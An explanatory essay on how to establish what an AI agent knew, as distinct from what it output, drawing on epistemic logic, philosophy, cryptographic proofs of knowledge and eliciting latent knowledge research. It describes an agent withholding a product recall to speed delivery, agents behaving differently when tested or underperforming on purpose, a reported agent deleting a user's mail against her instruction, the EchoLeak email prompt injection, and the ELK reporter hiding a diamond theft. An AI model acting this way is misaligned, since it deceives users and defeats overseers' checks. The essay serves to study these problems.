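# Verifying what an AI agent knows, as distinct from what it outputs

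## What it can mean to say that an agent knew something

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. It reads messages and documents, calls other programs, places orders, and often keeps notes from one session to the next. The people who rely on it can see its output, which includes its answers, tool calls and, where the developer shows it, written reasoning, but they cannot see what information it held while producing that output. Verifying what an agent knows means gathering evidence about that information, by methods that range from questioning the agent to taking measurements inside the model. Each method requires first deciding what "knew" means, because in ordinary use the word covers several situations.

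Suppose a company lets an agent buy spare parts. On Monday, a recall notice for a valve reaches a mailbox the agent can search. On Tuesday, the agent orders the valve and sends the buyer a one-line confirmation. Did the agent know about the recall?

Suppose an agent orders a recalled valve on Tuesday and sends a confirmation that doesn't mention the recall. The same order and the same confirmation, word for word, could come about in several ways. The agent may never have opened the recall notice. It may have read the notice on Monday, but then its working text grew too long and the software replaced the older part with a summary that left out the recall. It may have written a line about the recall in a memory file and not checked the file before ordering. It may have retrieved that line on Tuesday, but the line had no effect on the order. Or it may have retrieved the line, ordered the valve,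 and deliberately left the recall out of the confirmation, for example because a warning would have delayed a delivery it had been instructed to speed up.

### Where the notice could have been

The agent is built around a model, whose weights are numbers set during training that store what the model learned from its training data. Training ended long before Monday, so the weights cannot hold this notice, though they may well hold the fact that valves of this make tend to fail. At each step the model processes a context, which is the text the software gives it, including instructions, messages, retrieved documents and tool results. The notice enters the context when a search returns it. As the model processes the context, it computes activations, which are vectors of numbers at each of its layers. The context can affect the next word only through these activations. Outside the model, the agent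 has external memory (files or databases that it writes to and can read back later) and tools (here, the mailbox search and the ordering system).

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the model alone as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses. The loop and memory around the model let an agent accumulate information. In Foster's account, an agent's beliefs may therefore be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters.

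A knowledge claim is a statement that a particular agent had particular information at a particular time, in a stated sense of "had". It can assert that the information was *stored*, in the weights or in a memory store; that the agent *read* it, so that it entered the context; that the model *encoded* it, so that someone could recover it from the activations; or that the agent *used* it, so that it changed what the agent did. At the moment of Tuesday's order these senses come apart:

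| What happened to the notice | Stored | Read | Encoded | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened | No | No | No | No |
| Read, then lost in a summary | No | Monday only | Monday at most | No |
| Noted in memory, not retrieved | Yes | Monday only | Monday at most | Not in the order |
| Retrieved and ignored | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Retrieved and withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the confirmation |

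In the table, "used" always needs an action attached, because the agent that filed a note did use the notice on Monday, to write that note. The row for the ignored notice has "probably" because text can sit in a long context without leaving a recoverable trace of the link between the recalled part number and the part on order. Only a test on the activations could settle whether there was such a trace.

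The last cell is hard to test because an experimenter who deleted the recall from the context and reran Tuesday would get the same order and the same confirmation, and might conclude that the information had played no role. Its role would show only if the experimenter also changed something else, such as removing the instruction to hurry. The withholding agent would then mention the recall, which an agent that had never opened the notice could not do.

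### Belief, ability and access

In everyday use, knowing something requires more than any of these four senses. Most epistemologists hold that nobody can know a falsehood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), and the traditional analysis adds that the knower must believe the thing and have justification for believing it. If the recall notice was a forgery, an agent that read and trusted it might have believed that the manufacturer had recalled the valve, but it did not know this, because there was no recall. An investigator could still establish that the agent had read the notice. The justification condition excludes luck. Someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Some philosophers also recognise a lighter sense that requires only true belief. A host who asks whether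 Eugene knows about his surprise party wants to hear whether he has found out, regardless of how good his evidence is. A manager asking about the valve mostly means "know" in this lighter sense.

A belief can be stored or active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes all year round that plaid ties are hideous (a dispositional belief) but only occasionally thinks about it (an occurrent belief). On a common view, the dispositional belief is a representation in memory, which becomes occurrent when Harry retrieves it for reasoning or planning. This is similar to the difference between a note in the agent's memory file and the same note being used in Tuesday's decision. Behaviour also doesn't always reveal belief. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had good reason to hide it, and someone observing his conduct would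 have had as little evidence to go on as the buyer who receives the confirmation. Whether any state of a language model counts as a belief is a separate question with its own criteria. An investigator using the four senses can postpone that question, because one can show that a text entered a context without deciding whether anything believed it.

Researchers who work on language models have often used "know" to mean something closer to an ability. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) calls the field's use of the word somewhat haphazard and cites an influential 2019 definition, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete one such sentence correctly and fail on another that means the same. It is also unclear whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it can say so but cannot say that he lives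 in Miami. *Defining Knowledge* also reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, openly accept the link to ability. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a certain set of abilities, and distinguish it from the "worldly" knowledge that people have.

The difference is simple in the purchasing agent's case. The agent may be very good at finding recall notices but not have run the search on Tuesday. Or it may have the notice in its context but be unable to match the manufacturer's part number to the supplier's.

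Even for plain facts stored in the weights, whether a model can produce an answer is a poor test of whether it has the information. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, and defines one relative to a method of scoring answers. A model's knowledge of a question is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, in which the method scores the correct answer higher. An external method may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while an internal method may use its activations. On about 1,700 factual questions and three open models with seven to nine billion weights, knowledge measured by the internal method was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for one model to 57% for another. On 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked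 the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

In the case of the unopened notice, the opposite mistake is to credit the agent with knowing everything it can access. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a way to decide which of that information to count. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They list four features that make the case convincing: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, its contents are directly available, he automatically endorses them on reading them,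 and he endorsed them once before, when he wrote them down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

The mailbox meets the criteria on this list poorly. Anyone can write to it, the agent has endorsed nothing in it, and on Tuesday the agent acted without consulting it. Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of the criteria for most people, and a searchable mailbox is fairly similar.

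A memory file does better, but how much better depends on how the software treats it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The platform inserts one curated memory file into the model's instructions, but the agent is only told to read the two most recent daily logs when a session starts. A line in the curated file therefore resembles an entry in Otto's notebook more closely than a line in a three-week-old log, which the agent isn't routinely told to read. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that consulting a notebook takes longer than a step of reasoning, so the notebook counts as extended long-term memory, and the context is a better candidate for working memory.

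If the agent could have looked up the recall but didn't, a manager might fairly complain that it should have known. The manager would need evidence about the agent's permissions and search functions to support that complaint. But being able to look up the recall does not make "the agent knew" true in any of the four senses.

### Why the claim needs a time

If a summary dropped the notice, "the recall was in the agent's context" is true on Monday but false on Tuesday. Something very similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked on a toy inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, the step in which the software condenses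 a context that has grown too long. She wrote that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting mail, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Goldman, 2026).

The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. If she is right, the agent knew her instruction in the sense of *read* when the session began, but no longer had it in its context when it issued the delete command. Her screenshot shows that she typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 and an order to stop at 6:03, and that commands kept running. The screenshot alone doesn't show whether her messages had entered the model's context by then or were still waiting in a queue.

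The parts of an agent also keep information for very different lengths of time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank them by how fast the evidence decays. Activations disappear first, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The assembled context is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logged it. Logs, document stores and the agent's memory last longer, but the stores and the memory keep changing. The weights and the training data are the most stable. If a line about the recall turns up in the memory file on Friday, it is weak evidence that the agent had that information on Tuesday, because the agent could have written it on Wednesday. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) concludes that incident reporters need a record of the run and a full copy of any memory the agent can write to, because a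 manipulated context may exist only before or during the run.

### Who needs to know, and what they can inspect

The developer's fix depends on what happened in the valve case. If the agent never opened the notice, requiring a mailbox search before each order would be enough. Otherwise, the developer would need to change the summarizer if the notice was lost, the memory lookup if the note was forgotten, or the model's training or instructions if it was ignored. None of these changes would help if the agent had the notice and withheld it. Evaluators, who test models before and after release, face a similar problem when they ask whether a model holds dangerous information or behaved well only because it recognised a test.

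Incident investigators ask what an agent knew after something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. It stresses that these categories serve to generate hypotheses and don't imply human-like mental states. Its case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Based on the public facts, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The paper concludes that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences to learn more.

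What an auditor can establish about an agent's knowledge depends on access. With black-box access, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines it, an auditor can query a system and observe its outputs; white-box access adds the weights and activations. Much of the evidence about an agent lies between the two, in logs, prompts, memory files and records of tool calls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this intermediate access grey-box and regard it as typical of a company that deploys someone else's model. In the valve case, an outside regulator could question the agent. The company could check whether the mailbox search ran on Tuesday and what the memory file contained, but only someone with the activations could test whether the model had encoded the recall when it placed the order. Outside evaluators of the leading models often have only black-box access, and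 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this is at the developer's discretion.

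## Why outputs alone do not settle what an agent knew

The purchasing agent's order and its one-line confirmation fit all five histories of the recall notice, from an agent that never opened the notice to one that read it and kept quiet. That might look like a quirk of the example, since the confirmation was short and nobody asked a follow-up question. But longer outputs and more questions run into the same difficulty, for reasons that fit into three premises:

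1. What an agent knows at a given time depends on its state at that time.
2. On any finite test, agents in different states, which differ in what they know, can produce the same outputs.
3. Nobody can choose between those states without assumptions about which states are possible and how each one produces outputs.

If all three hold, every claim about what an agent knew depends on assumptions as well as outputs, and whoever makes the claim has to defend those assumptions.

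### Knowledge as a function of state

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has an exact version of the premise about state. In the 1980s computer scientists used it to reason about networks in which each machine has information about only part of what happens. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) distinguishes the global state, which covers the environment and every machine at one moment, from the local state of a single machine. A machine knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state in which the machine has the same local state. If a thermometer shows a minus sign whenever it is freezing and at no other time, then it knows, in this sense, that it is freezing when the sign is showing. If the sign sometimes sticks in warm weather, the thermometer does not know this even on a freezing day, when the sign is correct.

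Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write the definition roughly like this:

$$(r,t) \models K_i\varphi \iff (r',t') \models \varphi \ \text{ for all } (r',t') \text{ such that } v_i(r',t') = v_i(r,t)$$

Here $r$ is a run, meaning one complete possible course of events, and $t$ is a time. The function $v_i$ gives agent $i$'s view, which is the part of its history or state that the analyst decides to count. The agent knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds at every point where its view would be the same. The textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives a more general version in its chapter *Completeness and Complexity*, where an agent knows a formula exactly if the formula is true at every state the agent considers possible. If the actual state isn't one of those, the formula may be false, and "believes"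 is a better word than "knows".

Halpern and Moses doubt that there is a single correct choice of view, and the choice matters a lot for the purchasing agent. If the view is everything the agent ever received, the agent that read the notice on Monday still knows about the recall on Tuesday, even though a summary dropped the notice. If the view is only Tuesday's context, the agent doesn't know, because a Monday without the notice could have led to the same summary. If the view includes the memory files, an agent that filed a note about the recall and never looked at it also knows. An investigator who says "it knew" therefore has to say which view she is using.

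She also has to say which runs were possible. If anyone can send the mailbox a forged notice, the agent could have exactly the same context in a run where the manufacturer recalled nothing, so it knows only that a notice arrived.

Under this definition, an agent can know something it has never worked out. Suppose the context contains the manufacturer's part number and a table that matches it to the supplier's. The agent then knows that the valve on order is under recall, even if the model never makes the match. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor can have this sort of knowledge without being aware of it or computing anything. Fagin and colleagues call the notion external, meant for a designer who reasons about the system, and add that a process can't answer questions based on it. The definition is best treated as an upper limit on what an agent knows. If the agent's state carries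 no information about the recall, the agent can't know about it in any stricter sense, but it may still have failed to use information that is there.

The same definition applies to the investigator, who sees only the order, the confirmation and whatever the agent says later. She knows that the agent had read the notice only if it had read it in every possible run that would have given her those outputs. She can rule out some runs by assuming, for instance, that this agent always mentions a recall that is in its context, but her conclusion is then only as secure as that assumption.

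### Right answers without knowledge, and knowledge without answers

Agents that knew different things can give the same answer. Suppose an agent ordered a valve on Tuesday, and on Friday its manager asks whether the valve was under recall at the time. An agent that never opened the recall notice has an even chance of guessing correctly, and a better chance if its weights hold the fact that valves of this make tend to fail. The manager can make guessing harder by asking for the notice's six-digit reference number, which a guesser has a one-in-a-million chance of getting right. But an agent that first opened the notice on Thursday will always get the number right, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent knew about the recall when it ordered the valve.

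Copied answers cause a different problem. Suppose another agent gives the purchasing agent ten likely questions about the order, with the correct answers. The purchasing agent repeats those answers perfectly but fails on an eleventh question. It had the information only in the limited sense that the ten answers were in its context. The manager would be wrong to take them as a sign that the agent could apply the recall to a new order.

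Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an extreme case of copying, a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Only so much typing fits into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though astronomically large. The programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type, yet Block argues that it has no intelligence, because it only looks up strings that other people wrote. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processing.

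Block used the lookup machine to argue against a theory of intelligence, and it is a slightly awkward case for knowledge. If the programmers finished their list the week before the recall, the list is the same whether or not the manufacturer recalls the valve on Monday. By the epistemic definition, that machine doesn't know about the recall, even if it prints a line saying there is one. If the programmers instead revised the list on Monday evening, after reading the notice, the list would carry the information and the machine would have it in the sense of *stored*. A judge who sees only the correct line can't tell which machine produced it. Nobody could build the full lookup machine, but a model that memorised the answers to a published test during training is a small version of it.

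An agent may also know something that none of its answers reveal. It may not mention the recall because nobody asked. It may have the fact in a file or in its weights and fail to retrieve it, as the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested sometimes did. Or it may conceal the fact. Philosophers used similar cases against behaviourism, the view that mental states are only tendencies to behave in certain ways, and Block recounts two of their arguments. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach observed that a person who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she recognises it, and not if she takes it for a tube of axle grease. What a desire leads her to do therefore depends on what else is in her mind. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it.

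The withholding agent is a less extreme version of Putnam's actors. What it does with the recall depends on its instruction to hurry, just as what the woman does about the ice cream depends on what she thinks it is. Training the agent to be open about such things would help, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

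### Is knowledge anything more than a pattern of dispositions?

A follower of Gilbert Ryle would reject the idea of a hidden state behind the outputs. For Ryle, as Block explains, calling a glass brittle just means that it breaks easily, without naming an inner cause. Likewise, saying that the agent knew about the recall would mean that it would act in certain ways: mention the recall if asked, avoid the valve if a safe one were available, and warn the next buyer. Daniel Dennett's position is milder and probably more popular among people who work on AI. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold brings a shortage of food, and on his view that description is justified because it helps people predict what bears will do. On either view, if two agents would behave identically in every circumstance, it makes little sense to ask which one really knew.

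Even if all of this is true, outputs alone do not establish what an agent knows, because a disposition covers an unlimited range of circumstances and a test samples only a few of them. Suppose that only twenty yes-or-no features of a situation matter, such as whether the order is urgent and whether the buyer is new. They combine into more than a million situations, and a thousand test questions cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. To draw conclusions about the rest, the tester has to assume that the agent behaves similarly in situations that look similar to her. The withholding agent violates that assumption because a single feature, the instruction to hurry, changes its behaviour. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could violate it in a worse way, by behaving differently in exactly the situations that the tester can observe.

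Block distinguishes a disposition from a capacity. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "if this input, then that output". A capacity's conditionals also include internal states, so they have the form "if the system is in this state and gets this input, then that output". A paralysed chess player has the capacity to find a good move but no disposition to make it. Similarly, the withholding agent has the capacity to report the recall. To bring this out, a tester has to put the agent into the right internal state, and she can't tell from its outputs whether she has succeeded.

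Delay also makes it harder to establish what an agent knew. The incident depends on how the agent was disposed to behave on Tuesday, given the context and files it had then. By Friday both have changed, so questioning the agent that day samples its current dispositions. Unless somebody saved its state on Tuesday, nobody can run the experiments that a dispositional account of what it knew then requires.

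The dispositional view contains good practical advice, which is to vary the circumstances, for example by removing the instruction to hurry. But to think of that particular variation, the investigator needs a guess about what is going on inside the agent.

### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

People often infer what someone believes about the world from how that person acts. A commuter who leaves ten minutes early whenever it rains presumably expects rain to slow the traffic. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of inference works for agents that are good enough at long tasks.

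The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an approximation of those probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of several sub-goals, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. An agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have.

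The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Say a worn valve opens on 70% of attempts, and the experimenter doesn't know this figure. She tells the agent that it can succeed in one of two ways. It can start by pressing button A, and then the valve must open at most $k$ times in 100 attempts. Or it can start by pressing button B, and then the valve must open more than $k$ times. The agent's first press reveals which outcome it is betting on. A perfect agent presses B as long as $k$ is below 70 and A once $k$ reaches 70. So the experimenter raises $k$ step by step, notes where the agent switches, and learns the probability without ever looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which limits how accurate the estimate is:

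$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A hundred attempts correspond to a depth of 201. With $P = 0.7$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.05, and making four times as many attempts halves this bound. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it maintains its modest success rate on sufficiently long tasks. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

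A second theorem in the paper shows that the first depends on the long tasks. If an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action, its behaviour gives no information about the probabilities. Such an agent only has to pick the best action, which it can do without representing how likely that action is to succeed.

This guarantee is an exception to the argument's earlier pessimism, but it still relies on the third premise. It assumes something about how states produce outputs, namely that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives. An agent that underperforms on purpose doesn't satisfy this assumption. Without such an assumption, it is too easy to fit beliefs to behaviour. As Richens and colleagues note, classical theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, though such an agent may have learned nothing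 about its surroundings.

The theorem also concerns a different kind of knowledge than the recall case does. The experimenter recovers how the environment generally behaves, such as how often worn valves open, but the manager wants to know whether one particular notice had reached the agent by Tuesday. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show what the agent uses its model for or support deeper claims about what the agent knows. The original proof also assumes that the agent observes everything, and the purchasing agent doesn't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to less general agents.

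Three of the researchers who proved the original theorem also worked out how far behaviour in one setting fixes what an agent would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works for ordinary patients, and observers have complete data on the results. Then a hospital wants to use it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Which treatment will the AI prefer? Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything anyone has observed and disagree about the new patients:

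| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI that runs on model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, while one that runs on model B will choose treatment 0. The models can differ because three-fifths of the ordinary patients never had the blood pressure the drug produces, so no data exist on how they would respond at that level, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't help.

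The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8. That range includes both negative and positive values, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer has a better chance of excluding a decision if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. If she knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, she can't exclude any decision. They apply the same reasoning to fairness, defined by whether the AI expects that a person would have had the same result if they had belonged to a different group. No amount of behaviour in the original setting can establish what the AI believes about this.

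These limits hold under assumptions that favour the observer: the AI's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects in the original setting, it chooses whatever it expects to work best, and the observer can see what it is trying to maximise. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs to deviate slightly from the observed frequencies, the range widened to between −0.55 and 0.88. When they dropped every assumption about how the AI's real objective relates to the one in the data, the observations placed no limit on its preference.

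This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent can accurately model how its environment responds to its own actions and still hold any of several views about what would happen if someone interfered with that environment from outside. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that the transition probabilities generally do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

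### A case in which outputs are enough

A machine can sometimes prove that it knows something by outputting a few numbers. For example, a server may need to verify that a user has a secret key, but the user must never send the key. Cryptographers solve this with a proof of knowledge. In the standard definition, by Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called a knowledge extractor, could compute the secret by running the machine. The less often the machine convinces the server, the longer the extractor may take. The definition doesn't depend on where or in what form the machine holds the secret.

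Claus Schnorr's protocol is a simple example. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime, in which only the remainder after division by the prime counts. Take the prime 23 and the base 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents only matter modulo 11. The prover's secret is $x = 7$. Everyone can see the public key $y = 2^7 = 128$, which leaves a remainder of 13. A round of the protocol goes as follows:

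1. The prover picks a random number, here 3, keeps it private, and sends the commitment $2^3 = 8$.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge $c$.
3. The prover sends back the response $s = 3 + 7c$ modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that $2^s = 8 \times 13^c$ modulo 23.

If the challenge is 4, the response is $3 + 28 = 31$, which is 9 modulo 11. The check works, since both sides come to 6. Now suppose that someone restores the prover to the moment just after it sent the 8 and gives it the challenge 6 instead. The response is $3 + 42 = 45$, which is 1 modulo 11, and both sides of the check come to 2. The two responses together give the secret away, because the private random number cancels out:

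$$x = \frac{9 - 1}{4 - 6} = \frac{8}{-2} = -4 = 7 \pmod{11}$$

So any prover that can answer two challenges after the same commitment contains enough information to compute $x$, however it works internally. The verifier only needs to send one unpredictable challenge, without rerunning the prover, because a prover that doesn't know $x$ can have prepared for at most one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use much larger numbers, which make its chance of success negligible.

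A written record of the exchange is much weaker evidence. Someone who doesn't know $x$ but knows in advance that the challenge will be 4 can choose the response 9 first and then calculate the commitment that makes the check work, which is 8. The record (8, 4, 9) is identical to the genuine one. The verifier is convinced because the commitment came before a challenge nobody could have predicted, and she knows this only because she was there.

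The argument works if the prover can, at least in principle, be run again from the same state with a different challenge, and if nobody without the secret can do the task. The second condition fails at the toy size, since anyone can try all 11 exponents. In real use the prime is so large that finding $x$ from $y$ is believed to be infeasible. The cryptographic and epistemic definitions of knowledge differ here. Since 13 is a power of 2 for only one exponent modulo 11, everyone who sees the public key "knows" $x$ in the sense of epistemic logic. Halpern and Moses recognised that their definition ignores computing power and that some applications need one that accounts for it.

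Proofs of knowledge are only an analogy for testing an AI agent, but they show fairly precisely that ordinary tests lack a guarantee that nobody could succeed without the information. An agent can answer "was the valve under recall?" correctly by guessing, by reasoning from the valve's bad reputation, or by repeating what someone else told it. A developer can often meet the condition about reruns by saving the weights, the context, the files and the settings for random choices, though an outside tester usually can't.

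A tester can get better evidence by planting a long random number in the notice. If the agent repeats the number, the contents of the notice almost certainly reached it by some route before it replied, though not necessarily by Tuesday. If the agent doesn't repeat the number, it may still have read it and left it out, just as a Schnorr prover that knows $x$ can send a wrong response.

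## Why rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honest reports

A developer who can't tell what an agent knows from its outputs could try to train it to tell her. She would ask it many questions, reward correct answers, and hope it keeps answering correctly when nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to do this reliably in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and researchers still call the problem by that title, or ELK for short. The knowledge is "latent" because it concerns facts that the person asking can't observe.

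### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that the owner doesn't know how to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera would record next. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of them could leave the camera showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

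To make that possible, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They can train it only on cases in which people are sure of the answer, such as a weaker AI's obvious attempts at tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the predicted footage. People are always right about the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. After a skilful theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

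Christiano and colleagues define knowledge only informally. They look for cases where a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and this improves the model's predictions. In the terms used for the purchasing agent, the model has encoded the fact and used it.

Better training data only partly solves the problem. Someone could tamper with the vault and label the footage herself, since she knows what she did and an observer might not. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then score worse. But a reporter that imitates an extremely careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would score at least as well as the direct translator and still miss a theft that relies on physics no human understands. Giving people AI assistants would help them detect more kinds of tampering, but not all. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in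 the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample.

Developers train models on questions whose answers they can check. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), for example, built 770 short exchanges from 385 school-level questions. In half of them, the model has just given a wrong answer, and the training text has it admit this when asked. The aim is for the model to also admit to hidden objectives when asked. But a model could fit all 770 exchanges by learning only to predict which answers a grader would call wrong.

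### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem mathematically, using the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The AI and its developers see the same reports, which give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed but don't mention sunshine. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was out.

A causal influence diagram represents this setting as a network of arrows. It connects chance variables (facts about the world), decisions (here, the AI's answer) and a utility, which is the reward that training tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing influences another. The weather reporter's arrows are:

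$$Y \to (M_1, M_2, M_3) \qquad (Q, M_1, M_2, M_3) \to D \qquad (Q, M_1, M_2, M_3, D) \to U$$

$Y$ is the sunshine, the $M$s are the measurements, $Q$ is the question, $D$ is the answer and $U$ is the reward. No arrow runs from $Y$ to $U$, because the developers can't grade an answer against sunshine they never observed.

A variable is *observable* for someone if it has an arrow into their decision, and *latent* for them otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. Even people who have the same data as an AI may know less. For example, a drone's operator can receive the same laser scans as the drone but be unable to interpret them. The buyer of the recalled valve can't observe whether the notice was in the agent's context on Tuesday unless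 somebody kept a log.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for how the world really works, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, for how the agent believes it works. An answer $D = y$ is *truthful* if $Y = y$. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more likely, given everything it sees when it answers (written $\mathbf{pa}^D$):

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

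Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they get an offside call wrong and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Even if his linesmen never err, he may overrule a correct call because he wrongly believes they were bribed, and he is still being honest. So a false answer isn't necessarily a lie, which complicates experiments. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier tests of lie detectors hard to interpret.

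The definition requires only a best guess, so an agent that is 60% sure of sunshine and one that is 99% sure both answer "sunny". Whether an answer counts as honest also depends on what the agent can see when it answers. A purchasing agent may therefore be honest when it says on Friday that it never saw a recall notice, if a summary that omitted the notice has replaced the original text in its context.

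In this framework, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy (a way of choosing answers) for every shift in circumstances, such as reports starting to come from a hotter country or the wind gauge jamming. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every such shift. If such an agent's reward depends on the real wind and it learns that the gauge has jammed, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. This is an idealisation, because no real system is optimal under every shift.

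### Three theorems

Theorem 4.1 partly justifies rewarding true answers as a way to get honest ones. If an agent sees enough to settle a question and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. More precisely, suppose that whatever the agent observes, only one value $y^*$ of $Y$ is possible, so that $\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^*}(Y = y^* \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) = 1$. Then there is a threshold $\delta^*$ such that if the agent's expected reward falls short of the optimum by less than $\delta^*$ under every shift, its best guess is always $y^*$.

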